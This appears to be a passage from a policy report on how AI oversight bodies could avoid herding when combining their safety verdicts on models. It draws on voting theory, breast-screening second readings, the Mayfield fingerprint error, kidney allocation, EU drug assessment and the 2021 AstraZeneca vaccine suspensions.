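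Voting in sequence can still do better than a sealed ballot in special cases. In one example, three people vote by majority, and each receives a good, middling or bad signal. A bad signal proves that the proposal should fail. In the best simultaneous vote, the proposal still passes if the first voter has a bad signal and the other two have good ones. If they vote in sequence instead, and the first voter opposes the proposal only after a bad signal, the others can infer her signal and vote the proposal down.

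### Followers in a joint vote

Dekel and Piccione show that voters can sensibly ignore earlier votes, but not that they will. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, found another equilibrium, in which people vote in turn and follow earlier votes just as they would if each decided alone. If both options start out equally likely and the evidence is equally accurate either way, everyone follows once one option leads by two votes. This can happen whatever number of votes the rule requires. The proof assumes that

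- everyone wants the others to choose correctly too,
- everyone has the same threshold, and
- everyone knows how accurate the evidence is.

Suppose A and B have restricted the model and everyone expects the others to do the same. If C clears the model because of a reassuring result, D and E dismiss C's vote as a deviation from the expected pattern and restrict the model anyway. C cannot change the outcome, so it has no reason to dissent.

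B does better to vote honestly and let the herd form than to try to prevent it by voting against its own evidence. Suppose A has restricted the model and B's tests are alarming too. If B restricts it, everyone follows, and the joint decision is right 84.5% of the time. If B clears it, C, D and E think that A's and B's results conflict and follow their own tests, and the joint decision is right only 78.4% of the time.

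The same five bodies can therefore end up in either equilibrium under the same majority rule. If they all follow their own tests, the joint decision is as accurate as with simultaneous verdicts (83.7%). If they follow a lead of two, it is only as accurate as with sequential verdicts (81.9%).

A body that cares about its own record is more likely to follow earlier verdicts. In the earlier example in which C's reassuring result contradicts A and B, C's dissent makes the joint decision 8.4 percentage points more accurate if D and E follow their own tests, but makes C's verdict 40 points less accurate. C therefore follows A and B if it gives its own record more than about a fifth of the weight it gives the joint decision. If votes were sealed, C could not follow A and B because it would not know how they had voted.

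Ali and Kartik also point out that an early vote can be influential even if it doesn't count, as in a straw poll. An institute that only advises could therefore start a herd among bodies that do have a vote.

### A small cost breaks the equivalence

Dekel and Piccione's result still holds if voters may abstain, as long as voting is free. *Sequential Voting with Abstention* (Battaglini, 2004) shows that if voting has even a small cost, simultaneous and sequential votes generally have different equilibria. If the cost is small and the required number of votes is well chosen, the simultaneous vote has only one equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, and it is better than every equilibrium of the sequential vote. In the laboratory, however, Battaglini and colleagues found that sequential voting combined the participants' information better.

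Oversight bodies pay for tests rather than votes, but cost matters in a similar way. In a sealed majority vote of five, each body's tests raise the accuracy of the joint decision by the 5.3 percentage points calculated earlier, provided the others test too. In a sequence, C's tests add 8.4 points if A and B disagree and 3.0 if they agree, which again averages 5.3. If each body runs its tests only when they add at least four points, all five test in the sealed vote, but in the sequence C skips its tests whenever A and B agree.

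### "Keep Ballots Secret"

In *Keep Ballots Secret*, Rhim and Goyal (2012) take an engineering approach to minimizing costly errors by a team of detectors. Each member has private evidence that may vary continuously in strength, and casts one vote for or against a hypothesis. The team accepts the hypothesis if at least L of its N members vote for it. Rhim and Goyal conclude that members do best to ignore earlier votes, whatever L is.

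Rhim and Goyal explain this by two effects that cancel exactly. Suppose A has restricted the model in a vote of five that needs three votes to restrict. B now considers danger 70% likely, which encourages it to restrict too. But only two more votes to restrict are needed, so B's vote decides the outcome only if exactly one of C, D and E restricts. In that case, their one alarming and two reassuring results lower the odds of danger from 7:3 to 1:1, where they were before A voted. Rhim and Goyal prove the general case by induction, since each vote leaves the same kind of problem with one fewer member and its own required number of votes.

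Their result depends on all members having equally good evidence and each casting a single yes-or-no vote that counts equally. They also assume that the first member votes the same way whether or not others will see her vote. They proved this only for two members, and checked it numerically for up to nine. Their assumption that everyone should require equally strong evidence in a simultaneous vote also rests partly on numerical checks.

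The title recommends secret ballots, but the theorem proves only that seeing earlier votes neither helps nor harms the team if members use them optimally. The argument for secrecy is that real members may not do so. Rhim and Goyal argue that each vote carries one bit, so if the first member's vote influences the second member's, the second vote carries less information about her own evidence.

### Sealed votes against the evidence

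Sealing prevents a body from reacting to other votes, but it does not guarantee that the body votes in line with its tests. Most proofs of the classic argument that a majority judges better than one person assumed that people vote for what their own evidence suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that it can be irrational for everybody to do so, even if they all want the same outcome.

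Suppose three bodies, A, B and C, each 70% accurate, cast sealed votes on a model under a blocking rule. The model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and approving a dangerous model is as bad as blocking a safe one. C's tests suggest that the model is dangerous.

1. If A or B blocks the model, C's vote makes no difference. C's vote is pivotal only if both clear it.
2. If A and B follow their tests, two clearances mean two reassuring results. The odds of danger are then 9 to 49.
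3. C's alarming result raises them to 3 to 7, a probability of 30%.
4. This is below the 50% threshold, so C should clear the model.

C votes against its own evidence without having seen any verdict, for the same reason it would join a cascade after two clearances. But if A and B reason this way too, their clearances are no longer reliable signs of reassuring results. If all three cleared every model, a clearance would be no evidence of a reassuring result, and C should block after an alarming one. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each body never blocks after a reassuring result and blocks 69% of the time after an alarming one.

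The table compares this with majority rule and with other ways of voting under a blocking rule.

| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Joint decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all follow their tests | 21.6% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Any one can block, all follow their tests | 2.7% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| Any one can block, all reason as C does | 14.1% | 49.9% | 68.0% |
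| Any one can block, two follow their tests and the third always clears | 9.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |

Strategic voting makes the joint decision slightly more accurate under the blocking rule, because it offsets some of the rule's excessive caution. But it also releases more than five times as many dangerous models as honest voting does, which a government that adopts a blocking rule presumably wants to avoid. The voting in the last row is also an equilibrium, and no other way of voting under this rule is more accurate. Three bodies that can each block a release are therefore at best as accurate as one body alone.

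Adding more bodies does not solve the problem. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, a rule meant to protect innocent defendants. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so she may vote to convict despite evidence of innocence. They found that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. In the oversight example, releasing a dangerous model corresponds to convicting an innocent person. If all bodies reason as C does, three bodies release 14.1% of dangerous models, five release 17.8% and ten release 20.3%. If ten bodies all followed their tests, they would release fewer than one in 100,000.

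People have voted this way in laboratory experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six that decided by majority or by unanimity, with or without discussing the case first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but the groups' joint decisions less well.

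### Matching the rule to the costs

Equally accurate bodies have reason to vote honestly in a sealed ballot if the voting rule makes the best use of honest votes. In the example, one alarming result out of three makes danger only 30% likely, so a rule that blocks the model after one alarming result is too strict for bodies with a 50% threshold. If they considered a miss at least 7/3 times as bad as a needless restriction, their threshold would be 30% or lower. The rule would then suit them, and none would have reason to vote against its own test result.

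Majority rule can fit the bodies' threshold just as badly. Suppose danger and safety are still equally likely at the start, but the bodies consider a miss four times as bad as a needless restriction. They then want to restrict a model when the probability of danger is above 20%. One body's vote decides the outcome only if the other two split. In that case, a body with a reassuring result would put the probability of danger at 30%, so it should vote to restrict the model despite that result.

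With a 10% prior and a 20% threshold, majority rule fits three bodies, as it fitted five in the earlier example. One alarming result out of three makes danger only 4.5% likely, so a blocking rule would fit only if a miss were at least 21 times as bad as a needless restriction. Some governments may think a miss is that bad for the worst risks. The same three institutes might then need one rule for biological weapons and another for ordinary cybercrime.

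The rule could also be changed so that a split vote leaves the matter undecided. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication between jurors or the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model. In each case, it finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity does better than any other voting rule.

For an AI model, the equivalent of a mistrial would be a new round of testing. Suppose three bodies with 70% accuracy release a model only if all clear it, block it only if all restrict it, and otherwise test again. A body with an alarming result can then object without fear of blocking a safe model, because a lone objection leads only to another round. If everyone votes honestly, the decision is right 92.7% of the time. This takes an average of 2.7 rounds, or about eight assessments. Each round must produce new evidence with independent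 errors, so repeating the same tests would not be enough.

### Reporting evidence instead of casting a vote

A vote is meant to influence the outcome, so how a body should vote depends on the rule and on what the others will do, whereas a test report means the same under any rule. If three bodies report their results and a coordinator applies the agreed threshold to all of them together, C has no reason to hide its alarming result, because the coordinator will weigh it against the two reassuring ones as C would have done. The joint decision is then right 78.4% of the time, even if each body formally keeps the power to block, because all three agree on what the pooled evidence implies.

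Dekel and Piccione accept that free communication would solve the problem for voters who all want the same outcome. Bodies with different thresholds may still have reason to misreport. Suppose A and B restrict a model when danger is more than 50% likely, C restricts it above 20%, and any one of them can block release. All three report their results before they vote. C will block after a single alarming result from anyone, since that makes danger 30% likely. If A's result is alarming, reporting it changes the decision only if B's and C's results are reassuring. A would want to release the model in that case, so it has reason to hide its result. A majority vote would remove this incentive, since A and B could outvote C, but C might then exaggerate its findings to persuade them. Feddersen told Susannah Chen (2002) that voting by unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have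 thought".

However, the coordinator can check a report, unlike a vote, by asking for the list of tests, the model's answers and the marking method, and by having someone rerun a sample. To hide a working attack it had found, a body would have to leave it out of the record deliberately, which is much riskier for its staff than voting to clear a model on balance.

The right remedy therefore depends on how the verdicts are used.

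| How the verdicts are used | Main problem | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Each body decides for itself | Later bodies follow earlier ones | Sealing the records until all have arrived, then pooling them |
| Majority vote in turn | Bodies may ignore earlier votes or follow them | Sealing the votes, if the bodies are about equally accurate |
| Any one body can block | Bodies may clear a model despite alarming results | Sharing evidence before voting, or a rule that fits the costs of error |

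A body that cares about its own record is tempted to follow earlier verdicts when it can see them. In a sealed vote under a blocking rule, the same concern keeps it honest, because only a body that cares about the joint decision has reason to vote against its own test results. Governments that seal verdicts should therefore judge each institute on its own findings and leave the joint decision to somebody else.

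### What today's oversight resembles

AI oversight today mostly resembles the cascade model, because the British, American and European bodies decide separately and no rule combines their verdicts into one. The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU, but its decision does not bind the US government. The British institute cannot block a release, so its verdict is more like a vote in a straw poll.

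The United States is a partial exception. The leading developers are American, and the government's interventions in June 2026 showed that it is willing to hold back their models. If the US government stops a model, nobody can use it, so the government has something close to a blocking vote, which no other government has.

The American result could influence a British institute's verdict even if the institute tested a model blind and at the same time as the Americans. The institute's advice would matter only if the US government let the release go ahead. If the US government tests every model and blocks any with an alarming result, the American result must have been reassuring whenever British advice matters. An institute that cared only about the effect of its advice would therefore reason as if it had received the model after the Americans had finished, and in the earlier example it would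 clear the model whatever its own tests showed. This matters less if the US government rarely intervenes. It also matters less if the institute publishes its test findings instead of only a verdict, because other governments can then weigh an alarming result for themselves.

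## Blind and informed second opinions in other fields

Doctors, fingerprint examiners and drug regulators also seek second opinions. In breast screening, researchers have compared blind second opinions with those given by people who knew the first. Experts who know an earlier verdict tend to move towards it, and how much harm this does depends largely on how disagreements are handled.

### Two readers for every mammogram

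Many European breast screening programmes have two specialists read each woman's mammogram. Each reader either clears the woman until her next routine screening or recalls her for further tests. A second reading can find more cancers even when it is blind, meaning that the second reader does not know the first reader's opinion. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 Dutch screenings, the first readers' recalls led to the discovery of 616 cancers. The second readers' recalls of another 612 women found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms.

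Radiologists in the south of the Netherlands also tested whether knowing the first opinion makes a difference. Between July 2009 and July 2011 they alternated monthly between blind and informed second readings. Second readers read 44,491 mammograms blind and 42,996 knowing the first reader's decision. A woman had further tests if either reader recalled her. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

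| | Blinded second reader | Informed second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 83% | 76% |

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, call this the only direct comparison they found in a screening programme. The difference in cancers per 1,000 women could be due to chance, but the difference in the share of cancers found is probably not. For each additional cancer found under blinded reading, the programme recalled about five more women, four of whom did not have cancer. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (2015) also reports a higher rate of needle biopsies that found no cancer under blinded reading.

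The lower recall rate suggests that the informed second readers followed the first readers' clearances. One recall was enough to send a woman for tests, so a second reader who agreed with a recall did not change the rate. If first readers behaved the same way in both kinds of month, the rate could fall only because second readers recalled fewer of the women whom the first readers had cleared.

Second readers apparently followed recalls as well. In an analysis of 84,927 of these mammograms, with blinded and informed groups of similar size, both readers recalled the same woman 622 times when the second reader was blinded to the first opinion and 842 times when the second reader could see it. Disagreements, in which only one reader recalled the woman, fell from 830 to 346.

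### What to do with disagreements

More disagreement is useful only if somebody resolves it well. The Dutch researchers later asked a third radiologist to judge the disputed mammograms and calculated what would have happened if that opinion had settled each case.

| Second reader | If the two readers disagree | Women recalled | Share of cancers found | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
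| Blinded | Recall the woman | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Informed | Recall the woman | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Informed | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

Blinded reading with a third reader would have found the same share of cancers as informed reading without one, with about a fifth fewer recalls. Blinded reading without a third reader found the most cancers but caused the most false alarms. A programme can therefore use the extra disagreement either to find more cancers or to spare healthy women unnecessary tests. Governments that pool blind verdicts on AI models face the same choice. If one alarming verdict is enough to restrict a model, blinding should reduce missed dangers but increase needless restrictions. If a further assessment settles disputes, there are fewer needless restrictions, but some of the safety gain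 is lost.

England's screening programme sends disagreements to a third reader or a small panel. Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The second reader was blinded for 34% of them, with the software showing only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

After arbitration, the centres recalled 39.6 women per 1,000 when the second reader was blinded and 41.6 when she was not. They found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 with blinding and 8.6 without, a difference small enough to be chance. There were 30.8 false alarms per 1,000 with blinding and 33.0 without. But blinding also led to about two more disagreements per 1,000 women that somebody had to resolve.

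The English centres chose whether to blind, so their results are weaker evidence than the Dutch ones. Centres that blinded may have employed more experienced readers. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.1% against 5.3%), even though the second reader had not yet given an opinion that could influence them. In the six centres that used both methods, the odds of recall were still about 12% lower with blinding, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect.

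### Why alarms and clearances spread differently

In the English study, informed second readers were more likely than blinded ones to agree with a recall, but no more likely to agree with a clearance. Among women attending their first screening, informed second readers agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time and blinded ones 69.8%. When the first reader had cleared the woman, both kinds of second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time.

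This is partly because a recall is stronger evidence than a clearance. Cooper and colleagues' figures imply that a first reader recalled about 74% of women who had cancer or developed it within three years, and 4.3% of the others. A recall was therefore about 17 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without, while a clearance was about a quarter as likely. By Bayes' rule, a second reader should still give a clearance some weight, but the English readers seem to have given it none.

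The rules for disagreements may explain the contrast with the Netherlands. A Dutch reader who overruled a clearance sent the woman straight for tests without needing a colleague's agreement, whereas an English reader only passed the case to a colleague and so risked little by disagreeing. If the same is true of oversight bodies, an institute will be more willing to object to an ally's clearance when the objection leads to another round of testing than when it blocks a release outright.

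How much readers defer to an earlier opinion also depends on whose it is. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland. Second readers started blind but could look up the first reader's opinion and name at any time. They agreed with the first reader more often when the first reader was more experienced, and less often when they were more experienced themselves. Differences in skill alone would not produce this pattern, because two people of given skill should agree equally often whichever of them reads first.

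de Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found. But they had only 11 readers, and the cancers found by individual pairs varied from none to 31 per 1,000 women, so they could easily have missed a real effect. They also could not tell which second readers had looked. They suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion so that they learn from it. That is good training, but it gives up the independent opinion of the person most likely to defer. A small institute that always assesses models after a larger one would be in the same position.

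Knowing the source of an opinion can also help. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the marks that a first reader had made on the mammograms of 220 women. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI system, and the second readers knew which in a random half of cases. In those cases, the odds that their final decision was right were about 40% higher, and they were about twice as likely to correct a mistake if it came from the AI system. The experiment included no blind second readings, and one of the researchers worked for the company that sells the system. Still, the results suggest that if a body must see an earlier verdict, it should at least know who gave it and how reliable they usually are.

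Despite this research, the NHS Breast Screening Programme in England lets each service decide whether the second reader is blind to the first reader's opinion. Its guidance, updated in March 2024, requires two readers and warns that the second may learn the first opinion from the accompanying paperwork. Similar leaks could undermine a sealed assessment of an AI model.

### Why screening can measure this and AI oversight cannot

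Screening programmes can compare methods because they handle many similar cases and eventually learn which verdicts were correct. A woman whose cancer both readers missed usually returns with symptoms within a few years, but an institute may never learn that it wrongly cleared an AI model.

Sample size is an even greater obstacle. In the English data, second readers agreed with 74.7% of alarms when informed and 69.8% when blinded. To detect a difference that large by the usual standards of a medical trial, a government would need about 1,300 initial alarms under each procedure. If oversight bodies assessed 50 models a year and the first body raised an alarm about ten of them, collecting the data would take 260 years. Governments will therefore have to choose a procedure without measuring its effect on real models.

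The mammogram studies mainly show that seeing an earlier opinion influences trained professionals, even when their job is to provide an independent check. They cannot show how large this influence would be among institutes. A radiologist in England reads at least 5,000 images a year and spends moments on each, while an institute spends weeks on one model and writes down its reasons. The longer work may make institute staff less inclined to defer, but each verdict they copy also matters far more than a copied mammogram reading.

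### The fingerprint from Madrid

Fingerprint examination shows how a few experts can get an important judgement wrong. In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators. On 19 March the FBI's laboratory wrongly identified it as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners, who knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed the match.

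The Spanish police reported on 13 April that the prints did not match, and an FBI examiner travelled to Madrid eight days later to discuss the matter. The FBI nevertheless arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court may need. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification and Mayfield went free the next day, after two weeks in detention.

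It looks like a textbook cascade, but the official inquiry gave it a more complicated explanation. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) names six major causes:

- The two men's prints were unusually similar.
- Examiners let Mayfield's known print influence how they read the blurred print from Madrid.
- They relied on extremely tiny details, such as the shape of the ridges' edges.
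- They explained away differences between the prints too easily.
- They did not consider how poor the similarities were.
- They did not re-examine the print after the Spanish report of 13 April.

The review discusses the lack of independent verification separately from this list, among other potential sources of error. An international panel of experts put more weight on procedure and blamed a failure to follow the proper steps of a fingerprint examination, the last of which is verification.

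The unusual similarity probably resulted from the way the FBI found Mayfield. It had searched a computer database, which returns the 10 or 20 people whose prints most resemble the unknown one. In 2011 the FBI's criminal file alone covered more than 67 million people. If only one stranger in ten million had a print similar enough to fool a trained examiner, a search of 67 million people would find about seven of them. The review warned, in a passage that Forensic Resources reproduces, that such searches can turn up a "confusingly similar candidate print".

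A verifier who did not know the first conclusion would have seen the same two similar prints and might have made the same mistake. Blinding would have removed only the influence of the first examiner's opinion. Similarly, if several AI institutes run the same misleading test, having them work separately does not improve the test.

The second cause on the list, which the review also calls circular reasoning, is that knowing the suspected answer changed what the examiners saw in the evidence. The investigators compared the features that the FBI first marked on the Madrid print with the examiners' interpretation of them after looking at Mayfield's print. The examiners had revised some of their readings and had found features that do not exist in Daoud's print.

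### Blind verification since 2004

The Inspector General made 18 recommendations, including blind verification. Five years later, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found that the laboratory had made significant progress on most of them, but had not yet carried out several of the most important, which depended on unfinished research. The laboratory had revised its blind verification procedures only in April 2011, as the follow-up review was ending.

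It had also changed the order in which a single examiner works. An examiner must now analyse and document the print from the crime scene before looking at any suspect's print. This addresses circular reasoning, because the record shows whether the examiner later changed her reading to fit the suspect's print.

Oversight bodies could adopt this rule with almost no extra work, even if their governments never agreed to seal verdicts from one another. An institute would write down what its tests showed before reading the developer's safety report or an ally's assessment. It could revise its interpretation afterwards, but readers of the record could see what it had found on its own and what it had changed.

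If a laboratory sends only its matches for blind verification, the verifier can guess the first examiner's conclusion from receiving the case. The laboratory therefore has to include cases where the first examiner found no match. Similarly, an AI oversight coordinator who requested second assessments only after alarming results would reveal those results to the second assessor. The coordinator would have to request second assessments of some apparently harmless models too.

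The Mayfield case is a single failure, so it cannot show how often informed verifiers repeat mistakes or how many of those mistakes blind ones would catch. It also does not show that outside experts need to be blind, since the Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion and still rejected it, which eventually exposed the error. The FBI failed by not looking again when another competent body disagreed. Sealed verdicts would not prevent that failure unless the bodies also agreed that all of them must re-examine the evidence after a disagreement.

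### Kidneys offered in turn

Organ transplantation fits the theory of cascades most closely, because patients receive the same offer one after another. When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, the allocation system offers it to patients on a waiting list. Each patient consults a doctor, then accepts or refuses. Later patients do not hear that doctor's opinion, but a patient far down the list can infer that everyone above her refused.

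Patients do refuse good kidneys for this reason, according to a study by Zhang (2010) that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite. *Counterbalancing Learning and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets* (Kang, Koren and colleagues, 2021) connects this with the wider waste of donated kidneys. More than 21% of the kidneys from American donors in 2020 went unused, while the typical patient waited over three years for a first transplant. Kang and colleagues say the reasons for the waste remain unclear. Some kidneys have faults that every doctor can see, and a patient may also refuse a mediocre kidney because she expects a better one later.

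Their model shows how easily a good kidney can be wasted. Suppose a kidney is equally likely to be good or bad, each doctor's opinion is right 70% of the time, and a bad transplant does as much harm as a good one does good. An undecided patient refuses the kidney.

1. The first patient follows her doctor. If the kidney is good, she refuses it by mistake 30% of the time.
2. After her refusal, the chance that the kidney is good is 30%. If the second patient's doctor approves of it, the chance rises only to 50%, so he refuses too.
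3. The third patient knows that the second would have refused in any case. She is in exactly the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her.

One mistaken opinion is therefore enough to waste a good kidney, and this happens to 30% of good kidneys, however many patients are waiting. If, say, 60% of kidneys are good, it takes two refusals to waste a good one, and 9% of good kidneys are wasted. Kang and colleagues prove that at most two patients determine the outcome.

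### A vote instead of a queue

One proposal is to offer the kidney to a group of patients at the same time. Each patient privately opts in or out. If a majority opts in, the kidney goes by lottery to one of the patients who opted in. If not, the next group votes, knowing how the previous group voted. Groups grow larger as refusals accumulate, because it then takes a larger number of favourable opinions to justify a transplant.

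With the same numbers as before, five patients deciding in a single vote reach the right outcome 83.7% of the time, the same rate as five simultaneous verdicts. When the offers are made in turn, the rate is 70%.

However, the groups cannot be too large. A patient whose doctor advises against the kidney may be tempted to opt in anyway, because she will receive it only if most of the others approved it. In a group of five, a kidney she got this way would be good 48.5% of the time, so she is better off opting out. In a group of seven, it would be good 56% of the time. She and others in her position would then ignore their doctors, and the votes would no longer reflect the doctors' advice.

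The proposal also fails if kidneys are so likely to be good that an unfavourable opinion would not lead a patient to decline. Kang and colleagues prove that a suitable vote works better than offering a kidney to one patient at a time if and only if the initial chance that the kidney is good is lower than the doctors' accuracy. Voting would therefore be most useful for kidneys of doubtful quality. Some American organisations that distribute organs already offer them to several patients at once without a vote, partly for speed and partly to avoid herding.

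For AI oversight, the useful part of the proposal is the sequence of groups, which resembles having three bodies test a model together and asking two more if the three disagree. The limit on group size matters less because institutes do not compete for a single prize. It would matter if a body gained something by being on the winning side, such as continued access to models.

Doctors learn how a donated kidney performs only if it is transplanted. Similarly, a government that restricts a safe AI model may never find out that it was safe. In both fields, a run of mistaken refusals leaves no evidence of the mistake, whereas the mammogram studies could follow the women whom readers cleared as well as those they recalled.

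One patient's acceptance ends the sequence, so only refusals can spread through the queue. With an AI model, both clearances and restrictions can spread, and clearances spread more easily in the examples where danger is unlikely at the outset.

### Two national teams for one medicine

Drug approval in the European Union most closely resembles what governments might build for AI. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency, which coordinates experts from national regulators. The agency's committee for human medicines appoints two of its members from different countries, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, who each lead a team of assessors.

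In the full form of the procedure, each team assesses the company's application and writes its own report, which it circulates to the committee about 80 days into the assessment. The other members comment, and the committee then agrees on one list of questions for the company. After the company replies, the committee recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission decides. This process is close to blind parallel assessment followed by pooling, in which the teams share their reasons as well as their conclusions.

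The second opinion is independent only if the co-rapporteur's team starts from the application. If the team critiques the rapporteur's report instead, it becomes an informed second reader. This saves work and may catch errors in the reasoning, but the second team is less likely to notice a problem that the rapporteur's team never raised.

With the usual 70% accuracy and even odds, two blind teams would disagree about 42% of applications, and when they agreed they would be right 84.5% of the time. If a team that had read the other's report dropped half of its disagreements, the committee would see disagreement in only 21% of cases, and agreement would be right only 75% of the time. The committee also reads the reports, so it could recover part of the lost information if the second team wrote down the doubts it had set aside.

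Even two separate reports share a weakness, because both teams rely mostly on trials that the company ran. If a trial was too short to reveal a side effect, neither team will find it in the data. AI institutes can do better because they can test the model itself, provided the developer gives them enough time and access.

The drug procedure cannot show how much the second report improves decisions, because there is no comparison group of similar medicines that one team assessed alone. It does show that governments can accept a few national teams doing the detailed assessment for all 27 countries. A group of AI institutes could likewise appoint two or three members for each model, which would limit the burden on developers and leave the other institutes free to question the reports. The group would have to choose teams with different methods and rotate them, so that the same teams did not make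 the same mistakes on every model.

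## Telling a cascade from ordinary agreement

European regulators assess a new medicine together, but each government decides whether to keep using it. In March 2021, more than a dozen of these governments suspended the same COVID-19 vaccine within a week. In early 2025, governments in Europe, Asia and Australia restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. *Europe's Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science* (Horowitz and Mueller, 2021), a New York Times report, described "a cascade of countries", and *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) described a "cascade of regulatory responses". In both, "cascade" means a quick succession of similar decisions, which the theory calls a herd. Whether either episode was an information cascade depends on why the later governments agreed with the earlier ones.

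### What each explanation predicts

Several things can lead oversight bodies to the same verdict, and each predicts something different about what would change a body's mind.

| Explanation | Why a later body agrees | What would change its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | It has read the same public data as the others | New data, whatever the others do |
| Similar private findings | Its own tests point the same way | New results of its own |
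| Legal or political pressure | A law, a minister or an ally demands it | A change in the law or the politics |
| Fear of standing alone | It doubts the others but would take the blame if they were right | Reversals elsewhere, or an authority that gives it cover |
| Information cascade | It believes the others are probably right, and its own tests cannot outweigh them | A modest new public fact |

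Precaution can work alongside any of these. If every body has a very low threshold for restricting a product, a few alarming reports are enough for each to do so without looking at the others' verdicts.

Agreement alone does little to distinguish a cascade from other explanations. At the usual 70% accuracy, five identical verdicts are 3.4 times as likely from bodies deciding in sequence as from bodies deciding independently. But if all five bodies rely on one public document and have the same threshold, they always agree, which makes unanimity 1.7 times as likely as it is in a sequence. Quick agreement is also weak evidence of a cascade, because a public event can prompt all the bodies to act at once.

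A cascade needs stronger signs than agreement:

- Later bodies held evidence against the verdict they gave, or could have gathered it.
- They would have acted on that evidence if they had decided alone.
- They change course when a modest new public fact arrives.

An outsider has no way to recognise a cascade in which the later bodies' own evidence supports the earlier verdicts.

The reaction to a new fact is the least reliable of these signs, because a cascade's fragility depends on who started it. If two equally accurate bodies started the cascade, a public fact no more accurate than one body's tests can break it. If a single body with 90% accuracy started it and the later bodies have 70% accuracy, the fact has to be about 79% accurate to break it.

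Fear of standing alone can also produce all three signs. A body may think a product is safe, restrict it because its neighbours have, and lift the restriction as soon as a respected authority allows it. Unlike a body in a cascade, it believes the product is safe even while restricting it. In the earlier example, C restricts the model against its own tests because the verdicts of A and B have convinced it that danger is likely. A body that puts the chance of danger at 30%, but would need 50% to justify a restriction, must have some other motive for restricting the model, such as fear of standing alone. The two motives can mix, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that most real applications combine information with rewards, punishments and the effects that people's choices have on each other.

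### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In early March 2021, reports accumulated of blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Austria stopped using one batch after a death. On 11 March Denmark suspended all use of the vaccine for 14 days. The Danish Health Authority's *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021) cites a death in Denmark, concerns raised by drug regulators and the precautionary principle. The authority wrote that it was too early to tell whether the vaccine had caused the clots, and that there was strong evidence that the vaccine was safe and effective. It also wanted to keep the public's trust.

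Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, knew of the Danish decision and at first did not follow it. Its *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), issued the same day, cites 11 reports of clots among about 1.2 million vaccinations in Germany. Across the European Economic Area there had been 30 among more than five million people, no more than chance would produce. Four days later the institute recommended a suspension. Its *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) cites a "striking accumulation" of new cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, combined with low blood platelets. According to *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022), the German authorities had counted seven such cases among 1.6 million vaccinated people, significantly more than they would normally expect.

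Germany's verdict changed when its own evidence did, so it was not in a cascade on either date. Other countries may still have had some influence. The German Federal Government's *COVID-19 vaccinations* lists suspensions elsewhere, along with the new cases, as reasons the regulator reassessed. But an institute is still using its own evidence when a neighbour's action prompts it to re-examine its data.

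Italy looks much more like a follower. On 11 March its medicines agency, AIFA (2021), banned one batch and said nobody had established a causal link. AFP's *Countries halting AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) reports that this ban triggered a similar one in Romania. Vaccination continued elsewhere in Italy, and Prime Minister Mario Draghi reassured the public. On 14 March the region of Piedmont suspended the vaccine after a teacher died the day after receiving it. The next day the German health minister telephoned his Italian counterpart, Roberto Speranza, about Germany's suspension, and Italy stopped using the vaccine nationwide. AIFA's *precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) gives only two reasons, precaution and consistency with other European countries' measures. It does not cite the teacher's death or any other Italian evidence.

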